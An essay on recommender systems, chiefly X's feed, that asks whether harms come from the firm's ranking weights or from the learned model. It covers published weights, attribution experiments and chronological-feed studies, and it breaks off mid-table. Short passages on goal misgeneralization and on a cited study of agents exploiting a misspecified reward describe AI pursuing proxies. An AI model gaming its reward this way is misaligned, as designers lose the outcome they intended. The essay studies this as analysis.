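# Do harms from deployed optimizers come from the objective a firm chose or from what the system learned?

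## How does a feed decide what to show, and which parts did the firm choose?

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will see from a stock far too large for anyone to look through. Social media feeds are the most familiar kind. Like ad systems and many chatbots, they are deployed optimizers, meaning systems in public use that select outputs to raise a chosen score. Some of these systems harm people. The cause may be the score the firm chose, what the system learned while raising it, or the people around it, and the remedy depends on the cause.

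When users of X, formerly Twitter, wrote angry replies to a politician's post, the feed showed them more posts like it. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed this in August 2026. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier as naming the "reply predictor" the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. Bier said that X knew this and that raising the value of predicted replies on friends' posts the month before had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no data for that figure.

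Bier's account gives evidence that X's system learned to do this, but also that X asked for it. In that account, the problem came from a predictor, which the system learned from data, and X fixed it by changing a weight, which is a number that someone at X set.

### From a pool of posts to a screen

X has published more about its feed than its rivals have, so it makes a good example. When someone opens the "For You" page, the servers first gather candidate posts from two sources, which X (2026) describes in the notes to its code. Thunder holds recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches the rest of the platform. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the search returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has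 already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts.

Next comes the ranking. For every remaining candidate a model estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, mute its author, report it, and so on. A formula turns the estimates into one number:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of an action, and wᵢ is the ranking weight the firm assigns to that action. The weights are positive for likes and replies and negative for mutes and reports. The system multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results for each post, and sorts the posts by their totals.

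After scoring posts, X's system adjusts some of the scores. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code as of August 2026, lists the adjustments. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score, and a further step accepts somewhat lower scores in exchange for variety. The system selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates. A separate visibility check drops posts that break X's rules, and 35 reach the user, sometimes reordered so that advertisements sit next to inoffensive material.

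The system then logs what the user does, including scrolling past, and uses that log in two ways. The model takes the user's recent actions as input, so an angry reply can quickly change the next batch of predictions without retraining. More slowly, the firm retrains the model on the logged actions. According to Shaped's *X's Open Source Algorithm*, Twitter continuously trained its 2023 ranker, a network of about 48 million parameters, on users' interactions with tweets. This creates a feedback loop, because the feed changes the behavior that the model is later trained on.

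### Two posts and the 2023 weights

Twitter published a file of its weights in the spring of 2023 and soon replaced it with an updated version. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no major platform had previously released its formula for engagement (recorded actions such as likes, replies and viewing time). Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces the updated file, which weights a like at 0.5, a retweet at 1.0 and a reply at 13.5. Many sources, including Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (2023), equate a reply with 27 retweets. That figure probably comes from the first version of the file. In the updated version, a reply counts as much as 27 likes.

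Suppose the user follows the politician from the opening case and a friend who has posted a holiday photo. The example below uses Twitter's weights and invented probabilities.

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Politician: probability | Politician: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
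| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.040 | 0.540 |
| Score | | | 0.195 | | 0.550 |

The user is ten times as likely to like the photo, but the politician's post still scores almost three times as high. If the angry reply then raises the predicted chance of another from 4% to 6%, the politician's next post scores 0.82.

Either of two changes would put the photo first. Twitter could cut the reply weight from 13.5 to below about 1.7 and leave the model alone, or the weight could stay the same and the model's estimate of the chance of a reply to the politician could fall below about 1.4%. The ordering depends on a chosen number multiplied by a learned one, and for a single post there is no fact about which of the two "really" caused it. We can only ask what would have happened if one of them had been different.

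The weights apply to predictions about one user. As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, which is usually tiny, and not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. Popular accounts often miss this. After the 2026 release, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because the report weight was −234 and the like weight was 0.5.

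### What the firm chose

The weights are set near the end of a chain of decisions that starts with the firm's business goal. Messing describes Twitter's goal in commercial terms: engaging posts keep people logged in, and people who stay see more advertisements and leave more data for targeting them. Twitter's own explanation, on the TensorFlow (2019) blog, was that users with a ranked timeline were more satisfied, had more conversations and were more likely to come back. This emphasizes the benefits to users, but it is compatible with Messing's account, because users who come back also see more advertisements.

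Nobody can compute the profit from showing one post to one person, so firms use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. One kind of proxy is the launch metric, which can shape a feed without appearing in the scoring formula. Before releasing a change to everyone, a firm tries it on a random share of users, in what engineers call an A/B test, and checks whether the metric went up. In the 2023 code, Messing found metrics that fed Twitter's experimentation platform, which staff had historically used to decide what to ship. One set tracked Elon Musk's personal experience of the site, and others tracked lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Messing pointed out that if Twitter required equal treatment of those lists before releasing a change, that requirement could have affected which safety features reached the public.

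The firm also chose the weights. Narayanan noted that Twitter kept them separate from the main code because they needed frequent tweaking. He was glad that the 2023 formula apparently ignored dwell time, which is how long a user lingers on a post, since people linger on trash they would never share. By August 2026, X was giving each predicted second of dwell time a small weight of 0.004.

According to a comment in X's source file, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens, so they are not a plain list of what the firm values. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists the August weights as 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. People rarely copy links, so the predicted probability is tiny and needs a large multiplier to have much effect on a post's score. The weights the firm chose therefore depend partly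 on the probabilities the system learned to predict.

The last link is the training label, the record that a model learns to predict. For replies, it is roughly whether this user replied to this post. Defining a label involves choices. A video under ten seconds long, for instance, can't earn X's video-viewing credit. A yes-or-no label also leaves out tone. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, points out that someone who quotes a post to attack it raises the same prediction as someone who quotes it to agree. Had X trained its reply predictor on friendly replies only, the angry user's history would have had much less influence. Part of what Bier blamed on the predictor therefore comes from a definition that X could have written differently.

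Together the weights and labels make up the objective, the measurable quantity that engineers build the system to raise.

### What the system learned, and what X changed in 2026

The model learns the remaining part, the predictions, from data. X's model infers that a particular user is likely to reply to a particular politician from records of what that user and millions of others did, without anyone at X writing a rule for it. Narayanan argues that the data matter more than the algorithm, so two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained with the same algorithm on different data. If so, much of the learned behaviour copies user behaviour, including what users do without much thought. In a study of X users reported by 404 Media, the gap between people's actions and their stated values appeared in their replies.

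X shifted more of its ranking to this learned part in January 2026. The old ranker used thousands of features, many of which engineers had designed by hand. The new one is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from the Grok-1 language model. It uses the sequence of a user's past actions, and X states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" along with most rules of thumb. Dataconomy quotes the researcher John Thickstun as saying that decisions were moving beyond what even the company's own engineers understood.

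That seems right about the predictions but less true of the formula that combines them. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale reports that the May 2026 version of the code still uses an engineer-tuned weighted sum, with 22 weighted actions, which the newsletter's author had assumed was gone. The transformer replaced the hand-built inputs, but people at X still set how much a reply counts.

For some months outsiders couldn't see those values. The January release had no weights, training data or trained model, PPC Land (2026) reported, and X cited "security reasons" for withholding the weights. In May the company added a small pre-trained model, but Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the code named more than sixty parameters and the file with their values was missing. X published the working weights on 13 August (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки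 ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). TechCrunch, in a report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, also said the release included them.

The current weights are public, and they keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the December 2026 code, a user named Mick reports a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested", down from −43.2 in August. X has also written a label that removes reply points from posts that fish for replies. Mick couldn't confirm that the label was active, because one switch is missing from the public code. More generally, outsiders can't check that X's servers run exactly the code X publishes.

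With the August values, which make a reply worth 5, the politician's post still leads the photo, 0.21 to 0.11. Bier described a "15x boost", but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the change adds 15 to the reply weight, making it 20, for original posts by people whom the user follows and who follow back. If the friend qualifies, the photo's score rises to 0.26 and it ranks first, even though the predictions are the same. A different prediction could also change the order. Without the boost, a predicted chance of only about 1 in 430 that the user will mark the politician's post "not interested" would lower its score to the photo's.

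### Outer and inner alignment

AI safety researchers use two terms for the question about X. Outer alignment concerns whether the objective is right, meaning that people would get what they wanted if a system achieved it perfectly. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective or some other aim that happened to earn the same score in training. When a system competently pursues the wrong aim in new conditions, researchers call it goal misgeneralization. For example, if the coin in a video game always lies at the right-hand end of the level during training, a program may learn to run right instead of seeking the coin. It will then still run right when the coin is somewhere else.

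On these terms, the angry reply looks like an outer failure, because the model correctly predicted a reply and the formula gave points for replies. An inner failure would occur if, for example, the model mistook one outburst at one politician for a general taste for political quarrels, and filled the feed with posts that ranked high but didn't get the replies X was rewarding. Bier's statement is compatible with some of each. Telling them apart would require comparing predicted with actual replies, or changing the weights while holding the predictions fixed.

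Goal misgeneralization describes feeds only loosely, though. X's ranking network is trained to make accurate predictions, and a short formula outside the network turns them into an order, so the network doesn't pursue engagement the way the game program pursues the right-hand wall. A bad prediction is an estimation error and needn't mean that the network has learned a different goal. Goal misgeneralization also assumes that training ends before new conditions arise, but a feed that trains continuously on reactions to its own output has no point where training stops.

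The formula also has no term for how a month of similar posts affects a user. It scores each post only on the user's response to that post. Launch metrics can cover the longer period. If a change makes users quarrel more and also return more often, staff who check return visits will keep it, even if nobody intended to reward quarrelling. In that case, much of the optimizing happens in the firm's release process rather than in the model.

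Whether an objective is the right one also depends on whose wants count. In the video game, the designer's wishes settle this. A reply weight of 13.5 may have served Twitter's business goal very well but the angry user badly. An engineer at the firm could then call the objective aligned, even as the user traced the harm to that weight.

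## What would it take to separate the objective from the learned behaviour?

The claim that a ranking objective caused some harm means that there would have been less harm if the firm had chosen another objective and changed nothing else. Blaming the trained model similarly means claiming that a different model would have caused less harm. Both claims compare the feed users saw with one they never saw, so whoever makes them has to specify that other feed.

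### Perfect pursuit of the objective

A policy, in this context, is a rule for choosing which posts to show to whom. H(π) stands for the harm that follows when a platform uses policy π, in whatever unit the researcher prefers, such as harmful posts per 100 shown. The comparison needs a baseline policy π₀, for instance a chronological feed, and the policy the platform has actually deployed, π̂. It also needs an imaginary one. π_J pursues the objective J perfectly, so that no other policy would score higher on J. Then:

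H(π̂) − H(π₀) = [H(π_J) − H(π₀)] + [H(π̂) − H(π_J)]

The left side is how much more harm the deployed feed causes than the baseline. The first bracket is the objective's share, the harm that would be added if the system did exactly what the objective rewards. The second bracket is the model's share, which comes from every way the real system departs from J, including estimation errors and misgeneralization. The equation is true by construction, since it only adds and subtracts H(π_J), and the difficulty is in finding the value of H(π_J).

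The model's share of the harm can be negative, because its errors can limit the harm the objective would otherwise cause. Suppose the objective rewards replies and angry posts draw the most, but the model is bad at spotting them. A better model would then do more harm under the same objective. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports this pattern in agents trained by trial and error on a flawed reward. Larger models scored higher on the reward they were given and lower on the one the designers wanted, and the drop was sometimes sudden. A firm that sees harm jump after a model upgrade may therefore blame the new model for behaviour the objective had rewarded all along.

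Nobody can observe π_J. Building it would require knowing how every user would respond to every candidate post, including posts no user ever saw. The objective also doesn't specify a time span. A policy that maximizes replies to the next post differs from one that maximizes replies over a year, because the second can gain by changing what people like. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) finds, in a mathematical model, that adding a penalty for harm to the objective may leave the best policy unchanged if the calculation ignores how recommendations shift users' preferences. What counts as perfect pursuit of the objective therefore depends on assumptions about users.

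The answer also depends on the baseline. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt X's 2023 ranker and asked whether its scoring rule favours tweets that link to low-credibility sites. In their data, the average low-credibility tweet got about a third as many impressions as the average high-credibility one, so these tweets did badly compared with a baseline of equal exposure. Li and Gao still conclude that the rule favours low-credibility tweets, because such tweets would do worse under their baseline, a different rule that holds a tweet back unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes. The two conclusions are compatible because they use different baselines.

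A chronological feed is a common baseline for measuring amplification. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) defines an account's amplification as the number of its tweets in users' engagement-ranked timelines minus the number in their chronological ones. But a chronological feed favours accounts that post often, so an account that posts every ten minutes can look suppressed just because the ranker shows fewer of its tweets than the chronological feed does.

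The chronological feed may not be independent of the ranker either, since users may have found some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) states the assumption behind such comparisons, that browsing one feed doesn't change the other. If it does, the feeds become more alike and the measured difference shrinks. In that audit, the estimate for left-leaning content shrank from −21.7% on the first day to about −6% within a week, then levelled off. The levelling off is evidence against a continuing spillover, but an early spillover could have produced the first-week change.

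### Two objectives and two models

The practical substitute for π_J is an experiment that varies the objective and the model separately. A platform picks two objectives and two models and assigns users at random to one of the four combinations. The numbers below are invented and show harmful posts per 100 shown to users.

| | Alternative objective | Engagement objective | Effect of the objective |
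|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| New model | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Effect of the model | 1 | 4 | |

Going from the old model with the alternative objective to the new model with the engagement objective adds 9 harmful posts. If the platform changes the objective first, that adds 5 and the new model then adds 4. If it changes the model first, that adds 1 and the new objective then adds 8. Nothing in the data favours either order. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages each change's contribution over both orders, which attributes 6.5 posts to the objective and 2.5 to the model.

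The two orders give different results because the two changes interact. If their effects added up, the new model with the engagement objective would show 11 + 5 + 1 = 17 harmful posts. It shows 20, and the extra 3 appear only when both changes are present. Perhaps the new model is better at predicting who will reply in anger, and that skill does much more damage when the objective rewards replies. The Shapley value assigns half of the 3 to each change, but this split is a fairness convention and adds no information about causes.

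It is also the wrong number for someone deciding what to fix. Starting from 20 harmful posts, changing only the objective removes 8, and restoring only the old model removes 4. Those add up to 12, more than the 9 to be explained, because either change removes the interaction, so the sum counts it twice.

The experiment doesn't recover the two brackets of the formula, because neither model optimizes its objective perfectly. The 5 and the 8 compare the two objectives only as these particular models optimize them. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the same model. New weights don't change the network on the first day, but retraining it on what users did under those weights does. Freezing the network separates the two causes in the short run, while letting it retrain is more realistic but mixes them again.

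The published study closest to this design is *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), by Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues. They had automated accounts replay the YouTube viewing histories of real Americans and recorded the 30 videos that YouTube suggested at each step. Three language models then reordered those suggestions based on the last ten videos watched. In one prompt, the researchers asked only for personalization. In the other, they also asked for a broader range of views and told the model to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down. The table gives the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above an ordinary one for viewers with right-leaning histories. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and YouTube's own order scored 0.48.

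| Model | Personalization prompt | Constrained prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 | −0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.26 |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 look interchangeable under the personalization prompt but are 0.14 apart under the constrained one. A researcher who had tried only the first prompt would have concluded that the choice between them didn't matter. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't promote the problematic videos under either prompt. It also declined 590 of 600 requests under a prompt that asked it to favour partisan content. Ghasemian and colleagues suspect that a similar safeguard operated in the main test, though they couldn't observe one.

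The loss from the constraint again depends on the baseline. On a similar scale for how well the order matched what the user went on to watch, the constrained prompt scored 0.07 to 0.09 lower than the personalization prompt, but no lower than YouTube's own order.

This is only a rough stand-in for a feed. Nobody trained the models on the prompts, so "objective" here means an instruction, and no user saw the reordered lists. The labels are also imperfect, since human reviewers agreed with 62% of the automatic labeller's "problematic" labels.

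The effect of an objective can depend on the platform's design as well as on the model. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) compares a "hot" ranking with newest-first order on several platform designs. The hot ranking was associated with far more likes on the TikTok-style design, but made almost no difference on those modelled on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. An estimate of how much harm comes from the objective and how much from the model on one platform may therefore not apply to another.

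### Equally accurate models that recommend different things

A firm that trains twice on the same data, with the same objective, can get two models that score equally well but recommend different posts. The two-by-two table leaves this out because it treats "the new model" as one thing. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, because the objective and the data don't determine which model training produces. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a problem for the whole field. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) uses a narrower definition, covering problems where competing models perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions, and measures how often this happens in forecasts of reoffending.

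In feeds, some of the tied models might show more harmful posts than others. The objective couldn't explain that difference, since the models score the same on it. If several policies tied for the best score, H(π_J) would also be a range instead of a single number.

Recommenders show this kind of instability. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, trained four recommenders on records of music listening, check-ins, Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts. They then deleted one interaction out of as many as 1.3 million and retrained with the same random settings. Accuracy hardly changed. For one model, the score for placing a user's actual next choice near the top went from 0.8250 to 0.8241. But the recommendations changed for all users. On a scale where identical lists score 1 and randomly shuffled ones about 0.5, most results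 fell between 0.75 and 0.95.

The objective partly explains this. Training rewards these models for giving a high rank to the item the user chose next. It doesn't constrain the order of the other items, which a feed also shows.

The cleanest version of the experiment comes from drug research. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) kept the data, architecture and objective the same and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting point of training. Three models reached nearly the same accuracy, between 0.908 and 0.922, but any two shared only about two of their top ten candidates. Breaking ties differently within one model kept about 9.9 of its top ten the same.

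It is uncertain how far this carries over. In *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty*, Schmidt and Hahn (2020) compared which items variants of one recommender left available to users, and most of the variants gave very similar results. Two lists of recommendations can also differ greatly and be equally harmless.

Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador (2021), in *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation*, measured something closer to harm, the share of misinformation in recommendations. They ran standard recommenders on data from 2,921 Twitter users who had shared false claims about COVID-19. When they set the share of misinformation in each user's history at 20% or 50%, recommending whatever was popular filled the lists almost entirely with misinformation. Matrix factorisation, which infers hidden patterns of taste, did nearly the same.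 Methods that look for similar users or similar items kept the share between roughly 10 and 30%. The pattern changed when the study used the original histories. A simulation in *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (2025) also found large differences between recommenders, with item-based and content-based methods spreading the least misinformation. But Fernández and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so their recommenders may simply have differed in quality.

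*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-day Netflix test on 8.5 million subscribers in early 2025, in which one group kept a frozen recommender while the other received every update. With the updates, viewing rose slightly and shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, although no update had targeted titles by popularity. The shift isn't a harm, but it looks like an unintended effect of better prediction. However, some updates also changed the weights given to user actions in the training data, so the objective changed along with the model.

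Li and Gao came closer to varying one part at a time, though in a simulation. They froze their ranker and changed only the scoring rule, then retrained the ranker from five random seeds and also tried other designs, including a transformer. The estimated effect of one new rule on low-credibility tweets' relative exposure was negative for all five seeds, ranging from −15.5 to −21.3. The result is therefore unlikely to have come from one lucky training run, but the size of the objective's effect still depended noticeably on which of several near-identical models was used.

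We lack a study that trains, say, ten rankers to equal accuracy on one objective and counts the harmful posts each one shows. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends the general practice of training several models under controlled changes and comparing their outputs as well as their accuracy. If harm barely varied across the ten rankers, the choice among them would matter little, but if it varied a lot, the firm could reduce harm by deploying a different one without doing worse on its own metric.

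### Checking predictions against what users did

An easier test for rankers like X's, which predict each reaction and then apply weights, is to compare the engagement the model predicted for harmful posts with the engagement they got. If the two match, the posts ranked high because the firm rewards that kind of engagement, and the objective is at fault. If the posts got less engagement than predicted, the model's predictions are at fault.

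In the earlier example, the model predicted a 4% chance of a reply to the invented politician's post. If 1,000 showings bring about 40 replies, the forecast was accurate. If they bring 10, it was too high, and with a correct forecast of 1% the post would have scored 0.145 under Twitter's 2023 weights, below the holiday photo's 0.195. If they bring 60, the forecast was too low, and a more accurate model would have ranked the post even higher.

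The nearest published method is a test for discrimination. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) starts from the fact that if a ranker maximizes only outcomes, swapping candidates should not improve the total. So if candidates from one group regularly do better than candidates from another group ranked just above them, the ranker isn't maximizing what it is supposed to. The paper applies this test to a LinkedIn system that decides whom to notify about a job. Men ranked just below women had systematically better outcomes, and the underlying scores confirmed that the system underestimated men.

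The same test would work for a feed if harmful and harmless posts replaced the two groups. It needs only the order and the outcomes, so an auditor could use it without seeing the predictions. The auditor would still have to know the weights to add up different kinds of engagement. Roth and colleagues note two complications. People engage more with whatever is at the top, so the auditor must first correct for position. A small bias can also go undetected, because an unfairly boosted post may still get more engagement than the one below it.

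Li and Gao didn't run this test, but their figures allow a rough version of it. Among tweets with the same total engagement, low-credibility tweets drew 24% fewer replies than high-credibility ones (1.6 against 2.1 on average), while the ranker's predicted chance of a reply was 16% lower. The ranker therefore got the direction right but somewhat underestimated the gap, which favoured low-credibility tweets on the most heavily weighted of the four actions in the reconstruction. This is weak evidence, because it compares probabilities with counts and the ranker is a reconstruction that uses 18 features where Twitter's used thousands.

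Even with a platform's own logs, feedback loops would make the result hard to interpret. Someone who has seen angry posts for a month may reply to them at exactly the predicted rate. The test would then indicate that the harm came from the objective rather than the model, even though the model's earlier recommendations helped to form the habit.

The logs also record reactions only to posts that the system showed. If a model wrongly predicts that nobody will react to a friend's photo, the system never shows the photo and the logs contain no evidence of the mistake. Overestimates are overrepresented in the logs, because the ranker selects the posts with the highest predictions, which are disproportionately those it has overrated. Even if a model has no bias overall, its predictions for the posts it shows will look too high. Comparing harmful and harmless posts that had the same predicted score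 removes some of this distortion. To remove the rest, the platform would have to show some users a random sample of low-ranked posts and record their reactions.

### What each study design changes

Few researchers can run all four conditions of a two-by-two experiment that varies the objective and the learned model separately, and most studies change whatever the researchers have access to. Switching users to a chronological feed removes both the objective's weights and the model's predictions, so it measures their combined effect but not how much each contributes. Outside researchers can re-rank a feed without the platform's help, but a re-ranker usually uses its own model, so the experiment can change the predictions as well as the objective.

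A simulation can change one part of a system and keep the rest fixed, but only by assuming that the rest would not have changed. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model of Italian Twitter with separate parameters for what users see and how they respond. To simulate a chronological feed, they altered what users see and left the responses as fitted. They also assumed that users retweet only accounts they had retweeted the month before. Real users might respond differently to a new feed, but the simulation rules this out by assumption.

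| Design | What it varies | What it holds fixed | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed switched off | Weights and predictions together, and often the pool of posts | The users and, at first, the accounts they follow | The objective from the model |
| Weights changed | The value of each predicted action | The predictions, until the model retrains | The new weights from the retraining that follows |
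| Re-ranking | The final order or selection | The platform's own model and its candidate posts | The new objective from the re-ranker's own model |
| Model changed | Architecture, training data or random seed | The objective, if the firm leaves weights and labels alone | One update from another, when the firm releases several |
| Simulation | Any single part | Everything else, by assumption | Real effects from effects of the assumptions |

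## What do experiments with chronological feeds show?

Two large field experiments have replaced people's ranked feeds with chronological ones, the first on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and the second on X in 2023. In both, the switch changed what people saw but didn't detectably change their political attitudes. The X experiment also switched people from chronological to ranked feeds, which did change some attitudes. Both experiments turned a whole ranking system on or off, so their results can't show whether the firm's objective or the learned model is responsible for the effects.

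### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly assigned consenting American users to either the platform's usual ranking or a feed with the newest posts first. Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's public-policy school, reports samples of 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, before and after the presidential election. It was part of a joint project between outside academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Meta recruited participants by placing invitations at the top of people's feeds, and those who accepted could answer five surveys and share records of their activity.

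People spent less time on the platforms when their feed was chronological. According to the project team's summary, NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The participants were therefore heavy users, and the switch cut their time by about a fifth. (Iyer gives the cut as 73%, apparently by misreading the same figures.) Some participants with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

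Chronological order also changed the content. The table gives each content type's average share of the feed and how much that share changed. "Untrustworthy" posts are those from accounts with two or more reports against them.

| Content | Facebook: share | Facebook: change | Instagram: share | Instagram: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| Untrustworthy | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
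| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

Some of these percentages look large because the shares are small. Out of every 100 Facebook posts, the chronological feed had roughly two more political ones, two more untrustworthy ones and one or two fewer uncivil ones. People also spent less time scrolling. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion, the total number of untrustworthy posts they saw rose by about a third and the number of uncivil posts fell by more than half. Whether the chronological feed was worse on misinformation, and by how much, depends partly on whether the harm comes from the share of untrustworthy posts or from the total number people saw.

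Facebook users with the chronological feed also saw less from politically like-minded sources (48.1% of the feed, compared with 53.7% in the algorithmic feed) and slightly less from politically opposed sources (18.7%, compared with 20.7%). A larger share of their feed came from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences.

Guess and colleagues predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarization, knowledge of the campaign and political participation. After three months, they found no significant difference in affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters), disagreement over issues, political knowledge or turnout. Reason's *our news feeds ourselves* (2023) quotes their conclusion that the findings "rule out even modest effects".

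Whether an effect counts as modest depends on what it is compared with. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect on affective polarization in three of the Meta experiments at less than 0.03 standard deviations, while such polarization in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years. If a feed had caused all of that growth at a steady pace, it would have added about 0.007 standard deviations in three months, well below what the experiments could detect.

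The strength of the evidence from the null result therefore depends on how attitudes form. If attitudes follow what people have read recently, three months without ranking should have undone years of influence, and the null result is strong evidence against the idea that the feed polarizes people. It is weak evidence if attitudes build up slowly and then persist. The Integrity Institute argues that the experiments were too small to test whether social media contributed substantially to polarization, although it sees other reasons to doubt that social media did.

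Little evidence supports another possible explanation, that the extra untrustworthy posts pushed attitudes one way and the loss of uncivil posts pushed them the other. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), a separate experiment during the same election cut what people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no measurable effects on attitudes. If those posts had so little effect, they can't have cancelled out much of the effect of seeing fewer uncivil posts.

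### The emergency measures

For much of the experiment, Facebook's ranked feed wasn't the usual one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original paper hadn't reported these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset of links shared on Facebook, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

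This matters because Guess and colleagues used the ranked feed as their comparison. They reported that the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower than the chronological feed's. The table shows the same difference as a 68.8% increase from the ranked feed to the chronological one. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

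A rough calculation suggests that the emergency measures could explain only part of the gap. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was 59. The measures overlapped with about 50 of the experiment's 90 days. If they lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% on those days, it would have been about 68 without them. On these assumptions, the ranked feed would still have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, compared with the 41% observed. To erase the difference, the measures would have had to cut the ranked feed's share by about three-quarters during those 50 days.

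The calculation combines two different metrics, since Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to news sites and the experiment counted all posts from accounts with reports against them. According to the letter, election misinformation may also have surged in the same weeks. If so, the effect of the measures was larger than 24%, and the usual algorithm's advantage was even smaller.

Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original authors agreed in their reply that their results apply only to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time. They said their paper had acknowledged that changes to the algorithm might affect the interpretation, and they stood by their overall conclusions. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent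 observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

The reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because the paper had suggested that algorithms in general "may not be the root cause" of rising polarization. The letter contains no evidence that attitudes would have changed if the comparison had been with Facebook's usual feed. But the experiment didn't test that comparison for most of its length, so its null result can't show whether they would have.

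The measures also show that Meta could reduce exposure to untrustworthy news by changing its own rules, without waiting for users to change. We can't tell which rule changes reduced exposure, because the public doesn't know the timing and effect of most of the 63 changes. Meta reversed the changes in March 2021.

### X in 2023

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that didn't need the platform's cooperation. X let users choose between an algorithmic tab, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so the researchers could pay people to stay on one of them. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, assigned each to a tab at random, and surveyed them again about seven weeks later. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed both surveys. About 85% said they had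 kept to their assigned tab always or most of the time.

At the start, 76% of participants (3,759 people) were using the algorithmic feed and 24% (1,206 people) the chronological one. This let Gauthier and colleagues test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, each time comparing people who switched with people who began on the same feed and stayed on it.

The effects below are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets where the paper's text reports them. Elsewhere, P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero.

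| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
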